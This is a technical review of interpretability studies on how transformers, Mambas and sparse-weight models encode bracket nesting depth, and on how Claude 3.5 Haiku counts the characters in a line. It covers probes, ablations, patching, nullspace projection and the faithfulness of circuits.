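An attention head computes its queries and keys by multiplying h by two matrices, W_Q and W_K. Both maps are linear, so the projection of a centroid is the average of its tokens' projections, apart from any normalization that comes first. Researchers can therefore multiply centroids by W_Q and W_K to see which values the head would match. Gurnee and colleagues used probe weight vectors instead of centroids, multiplying those for the current character count by W_Q and those for the line width by W_K. In one head, each count aligned almost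 perfectly with a slightly larger width, which makes the head attend strongly as a line nears its end.

Bassi and Tomar project the centroids through W_Q only and summarize the result in three scores:

- **Twist** is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between two lists of distances: those between every pair of centroids in the residual stream, and those between the same pairs after projection. It is 0 if the head preserves the relative distances.
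- **Alignment** is the share of variance that the first principal component explains among the projected centroids.
- **Ordinality** is the absolute rank correlation between the true values and the projected centroids' positions on that component. It is 1 if they are in perfect order, in either direction.

Suppose the centroids for depths 0 to 3 are (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 0) and (3, 2). The first coordinate equals the depth, and the second is 0 for even depths and 2 for odd ones.

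| What the head's query reads | Projected centroids | Twist | Alignment | Ordinality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 0), (3, 2) | 0 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| First coordinate | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Second coordinate | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.45 |

Twist alone would not distinguish the last two heads, because both rearrange the centroids and flatten them onto a line. Only the head that reads the first coordinate preserves depth. Ordinality can also miss a code that runs in perfect order around a circle, since such a code rises and then falls along any single component. Because the scores leave out the keys, they can't show what the head attends to.

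### Traps in reading depth

A probe may predict depth from the token itself. A token made of two opening brackets can't have a depth below 2, and `def` in Python is almost always at depth 0. Bassi and Tomar suspect that such shortcuts affected their depth probes, which scored at least 99% on training tokens but only 53–57% on new ones. The gap may also come from the size of the vectors. Each has more than 2,000 entries, enough for a linear classifier to fit almost any two-way labelling of the 4,000 training tokens.

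Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this kind of memorization. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels. On ELMo, an older language model built from LSTMs, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second, but the second was more selective, possibly because word identity is easier to read from the first.

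Assigning a random label to each token type doesn't work well as a control for bracket strings, because a probe can memorize labels for four or six symbols. Jiang instead swapped whole sequences of depth labels between strings. The control probes stayed near 24% accuracy, which is what position alone allows, while the real probes reached 100%. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, also randomized the labels when they probed one-layer transformers for depth, and the control accuracy stayed near chance. As a further check, they ran their probes on a network compiled from a hand-written program for balanced brackets and found the depth there too. They caution that probes give no causal information, which requires an intervention such as ablation.

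Accuracy can also be misleading when most tokens are at the same depth. If 90% of tokens are at depth 0 and the rest are spread over six other depths, a probe that always predicts 0 is 90% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each depth, is only 1/7, or 14%. Jiang found that the two measures differed by up to 0.55 on Python code, where most tokens are at shallow depths. PCA on centroids has the opposite bias, because it gives a depth with 20 tokens the same weight as one with 20,000, even though the smaller group's centroid is much noisier.

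Skewed labels can also produce a high score before the model has done much computation. In Jiang's Python test, probes at the input layer already scored 85.9% for Pythia-160M, a small transformer, and 81.6% for Mamba-130M. A token's embedding contains no information about earlier tokens, so a probe on the embeddings gives a baseline for deeper layers. Jiang compared how quickly accuracy rose through the layers instead of comparing final scores. Pythia came within one percentage point of its best accuracy 55% of the way through its layers, and Mamba 83% of the way through.

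## What models trained on brackets encode and what they use

To test whether a model uses the depth that a probe can read, researchers change the model's vectors during a run and measure the effect on its predictions. An ablation deletes part of a vector, such as everything along one direction. Activation patching replaces part of a vector with the same part from another run. These tests have given seemingly contradictory results on small networks trained only on brackets. Deleting a depth direction ruined the output of one transformer and made no difference to another.

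### Interleaved brackets

Tiwari and colleagues trained their one-layer, four-head transformers on Dyck-1 (balanced strings with one type of bracket) and on Shuffle-k, which interleaves k such strings. `([)]` is legal in Shuffle-2 because the round and square brackets each balance separately, but it is illegal in Dyck-2. A Shuffle-k string has k separate depths rather than a single stack, and a closer may come next whenever the depth for its own type is above zero.

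Tiwari and colleagues' depth probe was more accurate than a control with randomized labels by 48.8 percentage points on Dyck-1. For the depth of one bracket type in Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6, the margins were 68.7, 83.6 and 85.8 points, so the Shuffle-6 probe was at least 85.8% accurate. The larger margins don't necessarily mean that models trained on more bracket types encode depth more clearly. When six types share a string of the same length, each type's depth stays lower and is probably easier to guess.

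Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, added the intervention. Singh trained the same kind of transformer on strings of up to 50 tokens until it marked every legal next token correctly, then fitted a depth probe to the last hidden state and extracted the unit direction w that dominates the probe's weights. The ablation replaces each vector h with

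h′ = h − α(w · h)w,

where α = 1 removes the direction completely. On Shuffle-6, removing the direction for any one of the six depths reduced the share of strings with no errors from 100% to almost zero. Removing random directions had no effect. Accuracy at individual positions fell much less, as one would expect from such a strict measure. If each prediction were right 90% of the time and errors were independent, only about 4% of 30-token strings would be free of errors.

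Singh removed the direction from the last hidden state and did not re-run the transformer. Only a linear output layer comes after that state, so the experiment shows that this layer uses the direction, but not whether attention uses depth earlier on. Singh also takes the collapse as a sign that the network has no backup encoding of depth. But the output layer's weights were fixed, so it couldn't have switched to a backup even if the hidden state contained one.

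### When the answer depends on the stack top

Sharma and colleagues studied a task in which each closing bracket depends on the top of the stack. Their two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, learned Dyck-(20, 10) from 10,000 strings. When the opening bracket was at least 10 tokens back, models with 16, 32 and 64 dimensions predicted 98.2% to 100% of closing brackets correctly. Four harder languages had up to 40 bracket types and depths of up to 18.

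Accuracy was near its ceiling after 5,000 of the 500,000 training steps, and by then a linear probe could also read depth from the residual stream. The final probe predicted depth only roughly, with a correlation of 0.67 and an R² of 0.44. A probe fitted to strings of at most 64 tokens and tested on strings of at least 128 did worse than always guessing the mean (R² of −2.20). In the harder languages, R² was 0.71 to 0.89.

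Deleting the depth directions in these harder models did not reduce accuracy on closing brackets. Sharma and colleagues got a similar result for distance, the number of steps between two tokens in the tree that the brackets form. Removing the two main distance directions did not reduce accuracy, while removing two random directions reduced it by 0.197. Removing the eight main distance directions reduced accuracy by 0.015, compared with 0.485 for eight random directions.

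The model could not reliably predict closing brackets without attention to the stack top. When a closing bracket is due, the second layer's head puts about 98% of its weight on the matching opener, whereas equal weights would give that opener less than 2%. Sharma and colleagues blocked this connection by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax. Accuracy fell by 0.967 on average across the four harder languages, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random connection. The remaining accuracy was about 0.046 with 20 bracket types, 0.033 with 30 and 0.025 with 40, roughly what guessing the type at random would give.

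Activation patching showed that the second layer's attention brings the bracket type to the position where the model predicts the closer. The researchers changed the type of one opener, which made the model predict the wrong closer, and then copied vectors from the original run into the altered run at the position of the prediction. Copying a vector from before the second layer's attention never restored the right answer, while copying one from just after it always did. As Sharma and colleagues point out, the later copy was guaranteed to work because everything after that step depends only on the copied vector. The earlier failure is informative because it shows that the first layer had not yet brought the type to this position.

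### Depth in the queries and keys

The hand-built two-layer network uses depth only to find the top of the stack when it chooses a closing bracket. A trained network that worked this way could need depth in its queries and keys and still perform just as well after depth is deleted from its final vectors. Sharma and colleagues probed the output of the last block, and they seem to have deleted depth there too.

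They also tested the queries and keys directly, by mapping the probe directions through W_Q and W_K and removing them before the head computed its scores. Attention to the stack top fell by 0.78, 0.82 and 0.89 when they removed 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. Removing them from only the queries or only the keys also did serious damage. The depth and distance directions therefore seem to help the head find the opener, which qualifies the claim that the model doesn't use them. These drops are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers don't report the effect of removing the same number of random dimensions from the queries and keys. In the residual stream, removing 8 to 32 random dimensions lowered accuracy by 0.49 to 0.75.

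Another of their controls casts doubt on the residual-stream ablations. A probe read the type of the stack top from the final vectors with 100% accuracy, but deleting the probe's direction did far less harm than blocking attention. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model uses the stack top in the attention pattern rather than in the residual stream, but the output layer reads only the residual stream, so the bracket type must pass through it. The small effect probably means the ablation left the type in place, and the same could be true of the depth ablations.

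Training doesn't always produce this circuit. One model trained from a different random start was about as accurate, but its specialized attention was in the first layer. The circuit also varied between models when Sharma and colleagues trained the architecture on subject–verb agreement. Each sentence had one subject, up to three phrases containing distracting nouns, and a final marker at which the model had to choose a singular or plural verb. Four models reached 99.2% to 99.4% accuracy regardless of the number of distractors. Blocking attention from the marker to the subject in the second layer reduced three of them to chance. The fourth got part of the information through its first layer, and failed only when the researchers blocked this attention in both layers.

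A probe could also read the number of distractors, at least on sentences like those it was fitted to, even though the verb doesn't depend on that number. But in these sentences, as in the bracket strings, the answer depends on a single earlier token. Sharma and colleagues note that such tasks may favour one sharp attention link, and that tasks which combine several quantities could show a smaller gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses.

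### Refitting the probe after an ablation

Jiang tested whether deleting a probe's direction removes the information the probe reads. Jiang trained four-layer transformers, Mambas and recurrent networks on one of three outputs: the current depth of a Dyck-2 string, the parity of a binary string (whether the number of ones so far is odd), or the running product of a series of permutations. After deleting the direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered vectors. In the transformer's first layer, the original depth probe and the new one were both 100% accurate. Across all tasks and architectures, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of 60 trained models.

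Jiang explains this with a two-coordinate example. Suppose a layer stores a binary value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The network's output collapses if its later layers read the first coordinate, but doesn't change if they read the second. In both cases y is still there, so neither outcome shows whether the network needs it.

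The example depends on the probe giving no weight to the second coordinate. A probe with a penalty on large weights would divide its weight equally between the two, and deleting its direction would erase y. A count with more than two values can survive deletion more easily. Suppose depths 0 to 4 each have their own direction, with probe weights 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Even with this weight direction deleted, a new probe with weights −3, −2, −1, 0 and 1 and a constant of 3 still recovers every depth exactly.

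Iterative nullspace projection addresses this by repeating the cut. It fits a probe, deletes its direction, fits another to what is left, and continues until no linear probe beats chance. Jiang then deletes all of these directions at once inside the running model and measures

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance).

A random subspace of the same size is the baseline, because deleting many directions does damage whatever they contain.

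Jiang also fine-tuned the pretrained models Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M on the tasks. Deleting one direction never lowered Pythia's above-chance accuracy on parity by more than 3.6%, and it lowered Mamba's by 0.02% at the layer where the probe worked best. Deleting up to 256 directions lowered it by 71% for Pythia and 89% for Mamba, while deleting random subspaces of the same size lowered it by 2.4% and 1.3%. The models relied on a representation that had looked irrelevant when only one direction was deleted.

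The method was less decisive for depth. In the four-layer models, probes were still 31% to 45% accurate after the method had removed its limit of 100 directions out of 128 dimensions, compared with 9% for chance. Removing that many directions damages a layer regardless of what they encode, so Jiang compares the models after 32 directions. The transformer lost 0.83 of its above-chance accuracy and two versions of Mamba lost 0.56 and 0.67, while they lost less than 0.04 when random subspaces were removed instead. Among the pretrained models, Mamba lost 0.71, compared with 0.10 for random directions, and Pythia lost 0.92, compared with 0.42.

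These losses measure how much a model depends on directions from which a linear probe can read the value. They don't rule out a nonlinear code, and they don't show where the model does its computation. In one Mamba trained on parity, 23 deletions brought the probe down to chance without reducing the model's performance, so the model could still solve the task without a linearly readable answer at that layer. Results also varied considerably between training runs. The 0.71 for Pythia on parity is the average of four runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35.

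### Does the output need depth?

The disagreement might come from differences between the tasks. Jiang's networks must output the depth, and Singh's must detect whether each depth is zero. Sharma and colleagues scored theirs on closing brackets, for which the top of the stack is enough.

| Study | What the model must output | What the researchers cut | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | Legal next tokens in Shuffle-6 | One depth direction, last hidden state | Nearly all error-free strings |
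| Sharma and colleagues | Next token in Dyck-(k, m), scored on closers | Depth directions, residual stream | None |
| Jiang, transformer | Depth in Dyck-2 | 32 directions, first layer | 0.83 of above-chance accuracy |
| Jiang, Mamba-130M | Depth in Dyck-2 | One direction, last layer | 0.007 of above-chance accuracy |

This explains the first three rows well. It also fits the query and key interventions, since depth can matter while the network locates the opener and become irrelevant afterward. Another experiment by Jiang shows that the required output affects what a network stores. Four-layer transformers saw the same Dyck-2 strings, but some were trained to output the stack top and others the depth. Jiang probed both groups for the stack top, using test cases whose answers could not be inferred from token counts and the last four tokens. In the third layer, the probe was 96% accurate for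 the first group and 54% for the second, where chance was 50%. The contrast did not hold in pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters when Jiang compared them at equal task accuracy.

The table's last row doesn't fit the explanation above. Mamba-130M had to output depth, and a probe read depth from its last layer with 99.0% accuracy, but deleting the probe's direction there barely reduced performance. The same kind of deletion four layers earlier reduced it by 46%. The effect in the last layer could be small because that layer encodes depth redundantly, or because the probe uses a different direction from the output layer. The explanation above also can't account for the small effect of deleting the stack-top direction in Sharma and colleagues' models, whose output needs the stack top.

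Jiang tested whether removing a single direction damages networks trained to output depth more than networks trained to output stack contents. Both groups had a direction whose removal did severe damage. At the most sensitive layer, the average loss was 0.40 to 0.95 for the networks trained on stack contents and 0.56 to 0.79 for those trained on depth.

So the required output probably explains part of the disagreement, and the choice of layer and the incomplete removal of depth probably explain much of the rest. None of the three studies used iterative nullspace projection to remove depth from a network trained to predict closers. The training task of Altabaa and colleagues would suit that experiment because it requires every legal next token, with a depth limit of 4 or 8, or no limit. If depth matters only when the output depends on it, removing it after the last attention step should cause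 errors about whether another opener or the end of the sequence may come next, but not about the type of closer.

### Counting or nesting

These experiments all intervene in a network whose task is known. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* whether a network's internals can reveal which of two rules it has learned when its training data fit both. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of round brackets as correct or incorrect. Every correct string was properly nested, and every incorrect one had unequal numbers of openers and closers. A network could therefore succeed by counting, which requires only that the depth ends at 0, or by checking nesting, which also requires that the depth never falls below 0.

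The two rules give different answers for strings such as `))((`, which the researchers left out of training and used as a test. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings like those in training, but their answers on the test strings varied. Sixty-six accepted every test string, as a pure counter would, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule. Some followed the counting rule, and 18 judged the test strings by their first symbol alone, though they did not do this on ordinary strings. Two-layer networks were the most likely to follow the nesting rule.

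Li and colleagues then examined how the attention heads treat ordinary strings. At the end of a string, some heads separate the positions where the depth is below 0 from all the others by giving one group more weight. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the test strings. However, only 68% of the networks that rejected most of the test strings had such a head. The rest may check nesting with nearly equal attention weights, which Wen and colleagues had shown to be possible.

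A head whose presence is a sign that a network follows the nesting rule doesn't necessarily help it do so. When Li and colleagues replaced all attention weights with equal ones, networks whose heads consistently favoured positions below depth 0 became worse at rejecting badly nested strings. Networks with a more common type of head, which favours those positions only if the string also ends below depth 0, became better at it, so these heads had interfered with the rule even though they were a sign of it. Because the intervention flattened every head at once, the effect can't be attributed to a particular head. The intervention reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.5% on average, so testing it only on familiar data would have missed most of its effect.

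The balance between the two rules depends on small details of the training data. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) retrained one version of these networks 100 times on each of three data sets. With the original data, the networks rejected 31% of the badly nested strings on average. Adding strings that would be balanced except for two extra closers at the end reduced the average to 0.4%, and all 100 networks learned to count. Adding a different set, with nearly equal numbers of openers and closers and depths mostly below 0, raised the average to 49.7%. Both rules reject all of the added strings, so those strings don't distinguish between the rules.

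Wang and Murfet chose the strings using the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely a solution's weights must be set. In the Bayesian theory they use, if two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the lower coefficient is more probable, and they assume that ordinary training is similarly biased toward it. The strings with two extra closers raised the coefficient of the nesting networks and hardly changed that of the counting networks, as intended. The other set was meant to raise the coefficient of the counting networks, but it lowered the coefficient of both kinds, and more so for the nesting networks.

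## A depth counter found in a model trained on Python

The experiments in the previous section searched ordinary networks for depth. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained networks to be simple enough to read one connection at a time. They used Python code as training data, and one model closes nested lists using a depth counter with only a few parts. Like the hand-built two-layer network, the counter averages over the brackets read so far, which gives depth divided by the length of the text. It lacks that network's step for undoing the division, which makes some of its errors predictable.

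### Sparse weights and pruning

In a dense transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to nearly every entry, or channel, of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues limited the number of nonzero weights in each matrix by keeping only the largest after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. A neuron in such a model can use only a few channels, so spreading one concept over many channels requires more of the limited nonzero weights. The direction that stores nesting depth can then be a single channel.

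Most of the models resembled GPT-2, with eight layers, 2,048 channels and a context of 256 tokens. The training text was Python written by earlier OpenAI models, including 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple and repetitive code.

For each of their 20 tasks, the researchers then looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. A node is a single MLP neuron, a single query, key or value channel, or a single residual channel as one layer reads or writes it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The pruning procedure learns an on/off switch for every node, with a penalty for each node left on, and stops at a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. It holds each switched-off node at its average activation over the training text, which is called mean ablation.

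Circuits from a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than circuits from a dense model that predicted Python equally well. Freezing only the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the model running severely impaired performance on the task.

### From brackets to a yes or no

In the bracket-counting task, the model chooses between the tokens `]` for a flat list and `]]` for a nested one. A row in the middle of a nested list normally ends in a third token, a bracket plus a comma, so a lone `]` is seldom right inside a nested list.

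The circuit starts with the embedding of `[`, which writes to residual channels 759, 826 and 1711. In layer 2, attention head 125 adds these up into one value channel, which is active at every opening bracket. The head's query is almost zero and its keys are constant, so it gives all tokens the same weight and writes the average of the bracket signal over the text so far to channel 1249. Gao and colleagues call this average the list depth. It is encoded along a single direction, with larger values at deeper positions.

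The model still has to turn that size into a choice between two tokens. Head 80 in layer 4 does this by using channel 1249 as its query. The heads in this model have an attention sink, a learned constant in the denominator of the softmax. When the depth value is small, the sink absorbs nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. When the value is large, the scores of the real tokens far exceed the sink, and the head writes to channel 1079, which raises the probability of `]]`.

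Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the bracket signal is 1 at an opener and 0 elsewhere, the layer-4 head's score for every token is 200 times the average, and the sink has a score of 30. With t tokens and a score of s, the share of attention that goes to the text instead of the sink is

t·eˢ / (e³⁰ + t·eˢ).

| Text | Openers | Tokens | Average | Score | Share on the text | Closer |
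|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.0005 | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 40 | 1.000 | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | 16 | 0.00002 | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a stray `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | 33 | 0.997 | `]]` (wrong) |

The long nested list has a lower average than the short flat one, so no cut-off can classify both correctly. More generally, a cut-off c works for both kinds of list only when 1/t < c < 2/t, which means for lengths t between 1/c and 2/c. An attention sink in the layer-2 head would widen this range, because it would add a constant to the denominator of the average and make the average depend less on length.

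Gao and colleagues don't mention any negative signal from closing brackets. If there is none, channel 1249 holds the density of opening brackets, which matches depth only until a bracket closes. For example, `[[1, 2], [3, 4` has three opening brackets but a depth of 2. This wouldn't hurt performance on the task, since the extra opening brackets push the model toward `]]`, the right answer. It would also mean that many short rows in a nested list keep the density up, and only a long row lowers it.

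### Two failures that the circuit predicts

Gao and colleagues supported this account by using it to predict errors on inputs unlike those they had used to find the circuit. To test a prediction about stray brackets, they put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` on the line above a flat list of five numbers. Python ignores comments, so the list should end in `]`, but the model output `]]`.

The other predicted error was context dilution, in the third row of the table. The researchers gave the full, unpruned model nested lists of increasing length. As the lists grew to about 70 elements, the activation of channel 1249 fell from roughly 0.28 to roughly 0.1, and the probability of the correct `]]` fell with it until the model preferred `]`. The activation fell more slowly than it would if the list were the only text in the average. Code before the list or a sink in the layer-2 head could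 explain the slower decline.

Dilution is the stronger evidence that the model averages. Any program that counts brackets without recognizing comments would make the first error, even one that keeps an exact running total, but an exact counter would have no trouble with a long list.

Similarly capable dense models also failed on long nested lists, according to a later version of the paper. Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness isn't specific to sparse weights. They report the dense models' failure only for long lists, not for the comment. The result covers only outputs, and nobody located a depth channel in the dense models. Those models might predict `]` after a long run of numbers for another reason, such as most long lists in the training code being flat.

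### What the small circuit leaves out

The published diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the six channels in the circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The diagram also leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7, which have another 1,217 edges. For comparison, the components of the circuit that closes a quoted string have 41 edges in all, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think they could have found the quote circuit without knowing the task in advance, but that it would be difficult to find the bracket circuit that way. They say they are "confident" about the quote circuit and "reasonably confident" about the bracket circuit.

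The researchers also simplified the bracket circuit by hand. Layer 3 contains a second counter. One of its heads does essentially the same averaging as head 125, another copies the layer-2 result, and layer 3 also writes to channel 1249. The researchers removed layer 3 and scaled up the layer-2 output to compensate. To test this, they replaced layer 3's contribution with a linear function of layer 2's and measured the loss on ordinary Python. The loss rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution, so the copy accounts for most, but not all, of what layer 3 adds to the channel. They ran the same test on the last MLP, which reads channel 1079, and the linear replacement raised the loss by about a fifth as much as deletion did. They acknowledge that rescaling can hide cases where a channel carries several things at once.

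Mean ablation is a fairly lenient test of whether the rest of the model is irrelevant. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, requires that a node outside the circuit can take any value it normally has without changing the result, and that activations with the same supposed meaning are interchangeable. The sparse circuits don't fully pass. To test the second requirement, the researchers replaced every node in a circuit with a two-valued switch, which worked for many tasks. But a node in the bracket circuit has three meaningful values, for positions outside any list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list, so an explanation of the circuit has to account for how large the activation is, not just whether it is on.

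The task has only two answers, so the model needs just one threshold to tell depth 1 from depth 2. A count of openers, a density of openers or the true depth would work equally well. Gao and colleagues did not test whether channel 1249 also separates depth 3 from depth 4, or whether the model can produce the right number of closers at those depths. The context is 256 tokens long, so the circuit never has to use an average over thousands of tokens.

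### Follow-up work in 2026

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, rebuilt the method and applied it to three tasks in simple English stories, such as choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. Sparse models again mostly had smaller circuits than dense ones. But pruning could also find circuits for things the model doesn't do. Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct last word was "is" instead of "he" for a male name, and "when" instead of "she" for a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes gave these altered answers more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronoun task.

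Some nodes also changed their role when the rest of the model was frozen. In another task, the correct pronoun was "him" or "her" depending on the first of two names, and the pruning examples always paired a man with a woman. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points. Many of the successful runs produced a circuit that almost always failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those sentences.

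This criticism applies less to the bracket counter than to a circuit supported by pruning alone, because the dilution test used the unpruned model. Drori also fixed deleted nodes at zero because this gave smaller circuits, but suspects that mean ablation would have been more faithful. One of the problems still matters for a depth stored as a magnitude. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the normalization step before the output scales up whatever remains. A signal that is weak in the full model can then look strong enough to produce the behavior by itself in the pruned one.

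There also isn't always one circuit to find. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers to predict steps in formal proofs. The overlap between the connections in a dense model's circuit and those in a sparse model's circuit was sometimes close to chance. The overlap between their sets of attention heads was high, but it fell sharply once they broke ties between equally important heads at random. The bracket counter comes from one trained model and has a near-copy in the next layer, so another training run might well arrange it differently.

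*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) counts a circuit as exact only if it gives the correct answer on every prompt in a fixed set. In a modified model the size of GPT-2, small circuits for choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket came close, but only a circuit that kept all 144 attention heads was exact. That task requires the type of the most recent unclosed bracket (the top of the stack), so it isn't a direct test of the depth counter.

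*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) returns to a sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues. The researchers deleted one MLP weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for where the deletion mattered, and tested the rule on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled had a rule that held up reliably, compared with 0.4% in a small dense model. The rules rarely extended beyond two or three neighbouring tokens, and none depended on a state such as being inside an open string. This would be expected if counting happens in attention, with a weight that responds to `[` acting as a local detector and depth appearing only when a head averages its signal over the text. But the rules had to be short Python functions of nearby tokens, so the method would probably have missed a weight that depends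 on depth.

None of these studies retraced the bracket circuit. Anyone can do so, because OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* provides the weights of the network, about 0.4 billion parameters.

### The cost of a readable model

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models of this kind ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and they had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

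They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. Changing the sparse model's channel for quote type and carrying the change across a bridge made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. They did not report the same experiment for depth, though it would be the most direct way to test whether dense models fail on long lists for the same reason.

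Other methods start from a trained model instead of training a sparse one from scratch. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a trained weight matrix by the product of two sparse ones and treats the coordinates in between as the units of a circuit. This worked on models up to Qwen3.5-27B with less than 1% of the data that comparable methods need, though the tasks didn't include closing brackets. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) continues training finished models of up to 7 billion parameters until only about 0.4% of the attention connections are left, with no loss in prediction quality. That approach may be a poor fit for this kind of counter, because head 125 attends equally to every earlier token and a penalty on attention connections would push a model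 away from that pattern.

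## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line

The bracket counter in the sparse Python model is small partly because Gao and colleagues limited the model's connections. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a dense model that Anthropic trained for general use, so its counts probably involve many more parts. Gurnee and colleagues traced one of these counts, the number of characters in the current line, from the token embeddings to the prediction that depends on it.

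That prediction is where the line ends. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed maximum width, and a model trained on them learns to predict a newline when the next word would not fit. One of the prompts has a limit of 50 characters. Its first two lines have 49 and 47 characters, and the third line so far is

`element with atomic number 13, also called`

which has 42. The next word is "aluminum". With the space before it, the line would reach 51 characters, so a newline should come first. If the atomic number is 50 instead of 13, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 characters and fits. To get both cases right, a model needs the length of the line so far, the width limit and the length of a word it has not yet produced, and none of these numbers appears in its input.

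The text doesn't state the line limit, but each line break shows that the last word fit and the next one did not. The first line has 49 characters, and adding the next word, "the", would have made 53, so the limit is between 49 and 52. If it is 51 or 52, "aluminum" would fit on the current line. A newline is therefore the best guess but not a certain one, and Haiku gives it a probability of 0.79. By the third line, Haiku put newlines in the right places with high probability at every width the researchers tried.

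Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching alone and made little progress. They were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width, and they didn't expect the model to store the line width only on newline tokens. They made more progress with an attribution graph, a diagram of how dictionary features excite or inhibit one another on a single prompt. In the graph, features for the current count and the line width fed into features for the number of characters left. Those features and features for the planned next word fed into features that predict a newline.

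### Deleting and swapping the count

Haiku stores the character count on a curve that lies mostly in six dimensions, and ten sparse features together cover the curve. Each feature responds to a wider range of counts than the one before, so the code is probably coarser toward the end of a long line. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the way animals perceive numbers, which is less precise for larger numbers.

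Dictionaries of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges. This is some evidence against Michaud and colleagues' worry that a larger dictionary might use more and more features to represent a single curve. A few features did split. Three of these were all active at about 20 to 45 characters, but one responded at every line width, one mainly in wide lines, and one mainly when the line was almost full.

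To test whether Haiku uses the curve, the researchers deleted the leading principal components of the centroids from the residual stream at one early layer. The loss rose sharply when the next token was a newline and hardly changed otherwise. As a control, they deleted a random subspace of the same size. They acknowledge that a subspace found this way could also hold unrelated information, but they think this is unlikely here because the count is active at nearly every token, which leaves little room for anything else.

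They then swapped one count for another on the aluminum prompt. If μ₄₂ is the average vector for a count of 42 and μ_c is the average for some other count c, the new vector is

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

They made this change at three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens, setting the earlier token's count 6 characters lower to keep the two counts consistent. The swap changed whether Haiku broke the line, and still did so when they restricted it to the six-dimensional subspace. This is stronger evidence than most depth experiments on small transformers provide, because a second copy of the count or accidental damage could not easily explain a prediction that changes to match the new count.

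### Counting with averages

An attention head returns a weighted average, and the average length of the tokens in a line does not show how many tokens there are. The hand-built networks for depth use the position to undo the division in the average. In Haiku, the layer 0 heads use the last newline instead.

Each of these heads has the newline as its default target. For the first s tokens of a line, the head attends only to the newline. After that, it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens, up to a maximum of r. The share of attention still on the newline therefore depends on how many tokens the line has. The head's output weights convert this into characters at about 4 characters per token:

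- If the head attends to the newline, it writes an estimate of about 4s characters.
- If none of its attention is on the newline, the line must be at least s + r tokens long, and the head writes an estimate of about 4(s + r).
- The head then adjusts the estimate upward if the tokens it attends to are longer than average, and downward if they are shorter.

Gurnee and colleagues examine one head in detail. It attends to the newline for about the first 4 tokens of a line and then to the last 4 to 8 tokens. With s = 4 and r = 8, its two estimates are 16 and 48 characters. The head adjusts these estimates for the lengths of the tokens, which vary. For example, ten 6-character tokens contain 60 characters, but an estimate based on an average of 4 characters per token would be 40. The head gets the lengths from the token embeddings, where lengths from 1 to 14 lie roughly on a circle, with a third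 coordinate that oscillates.

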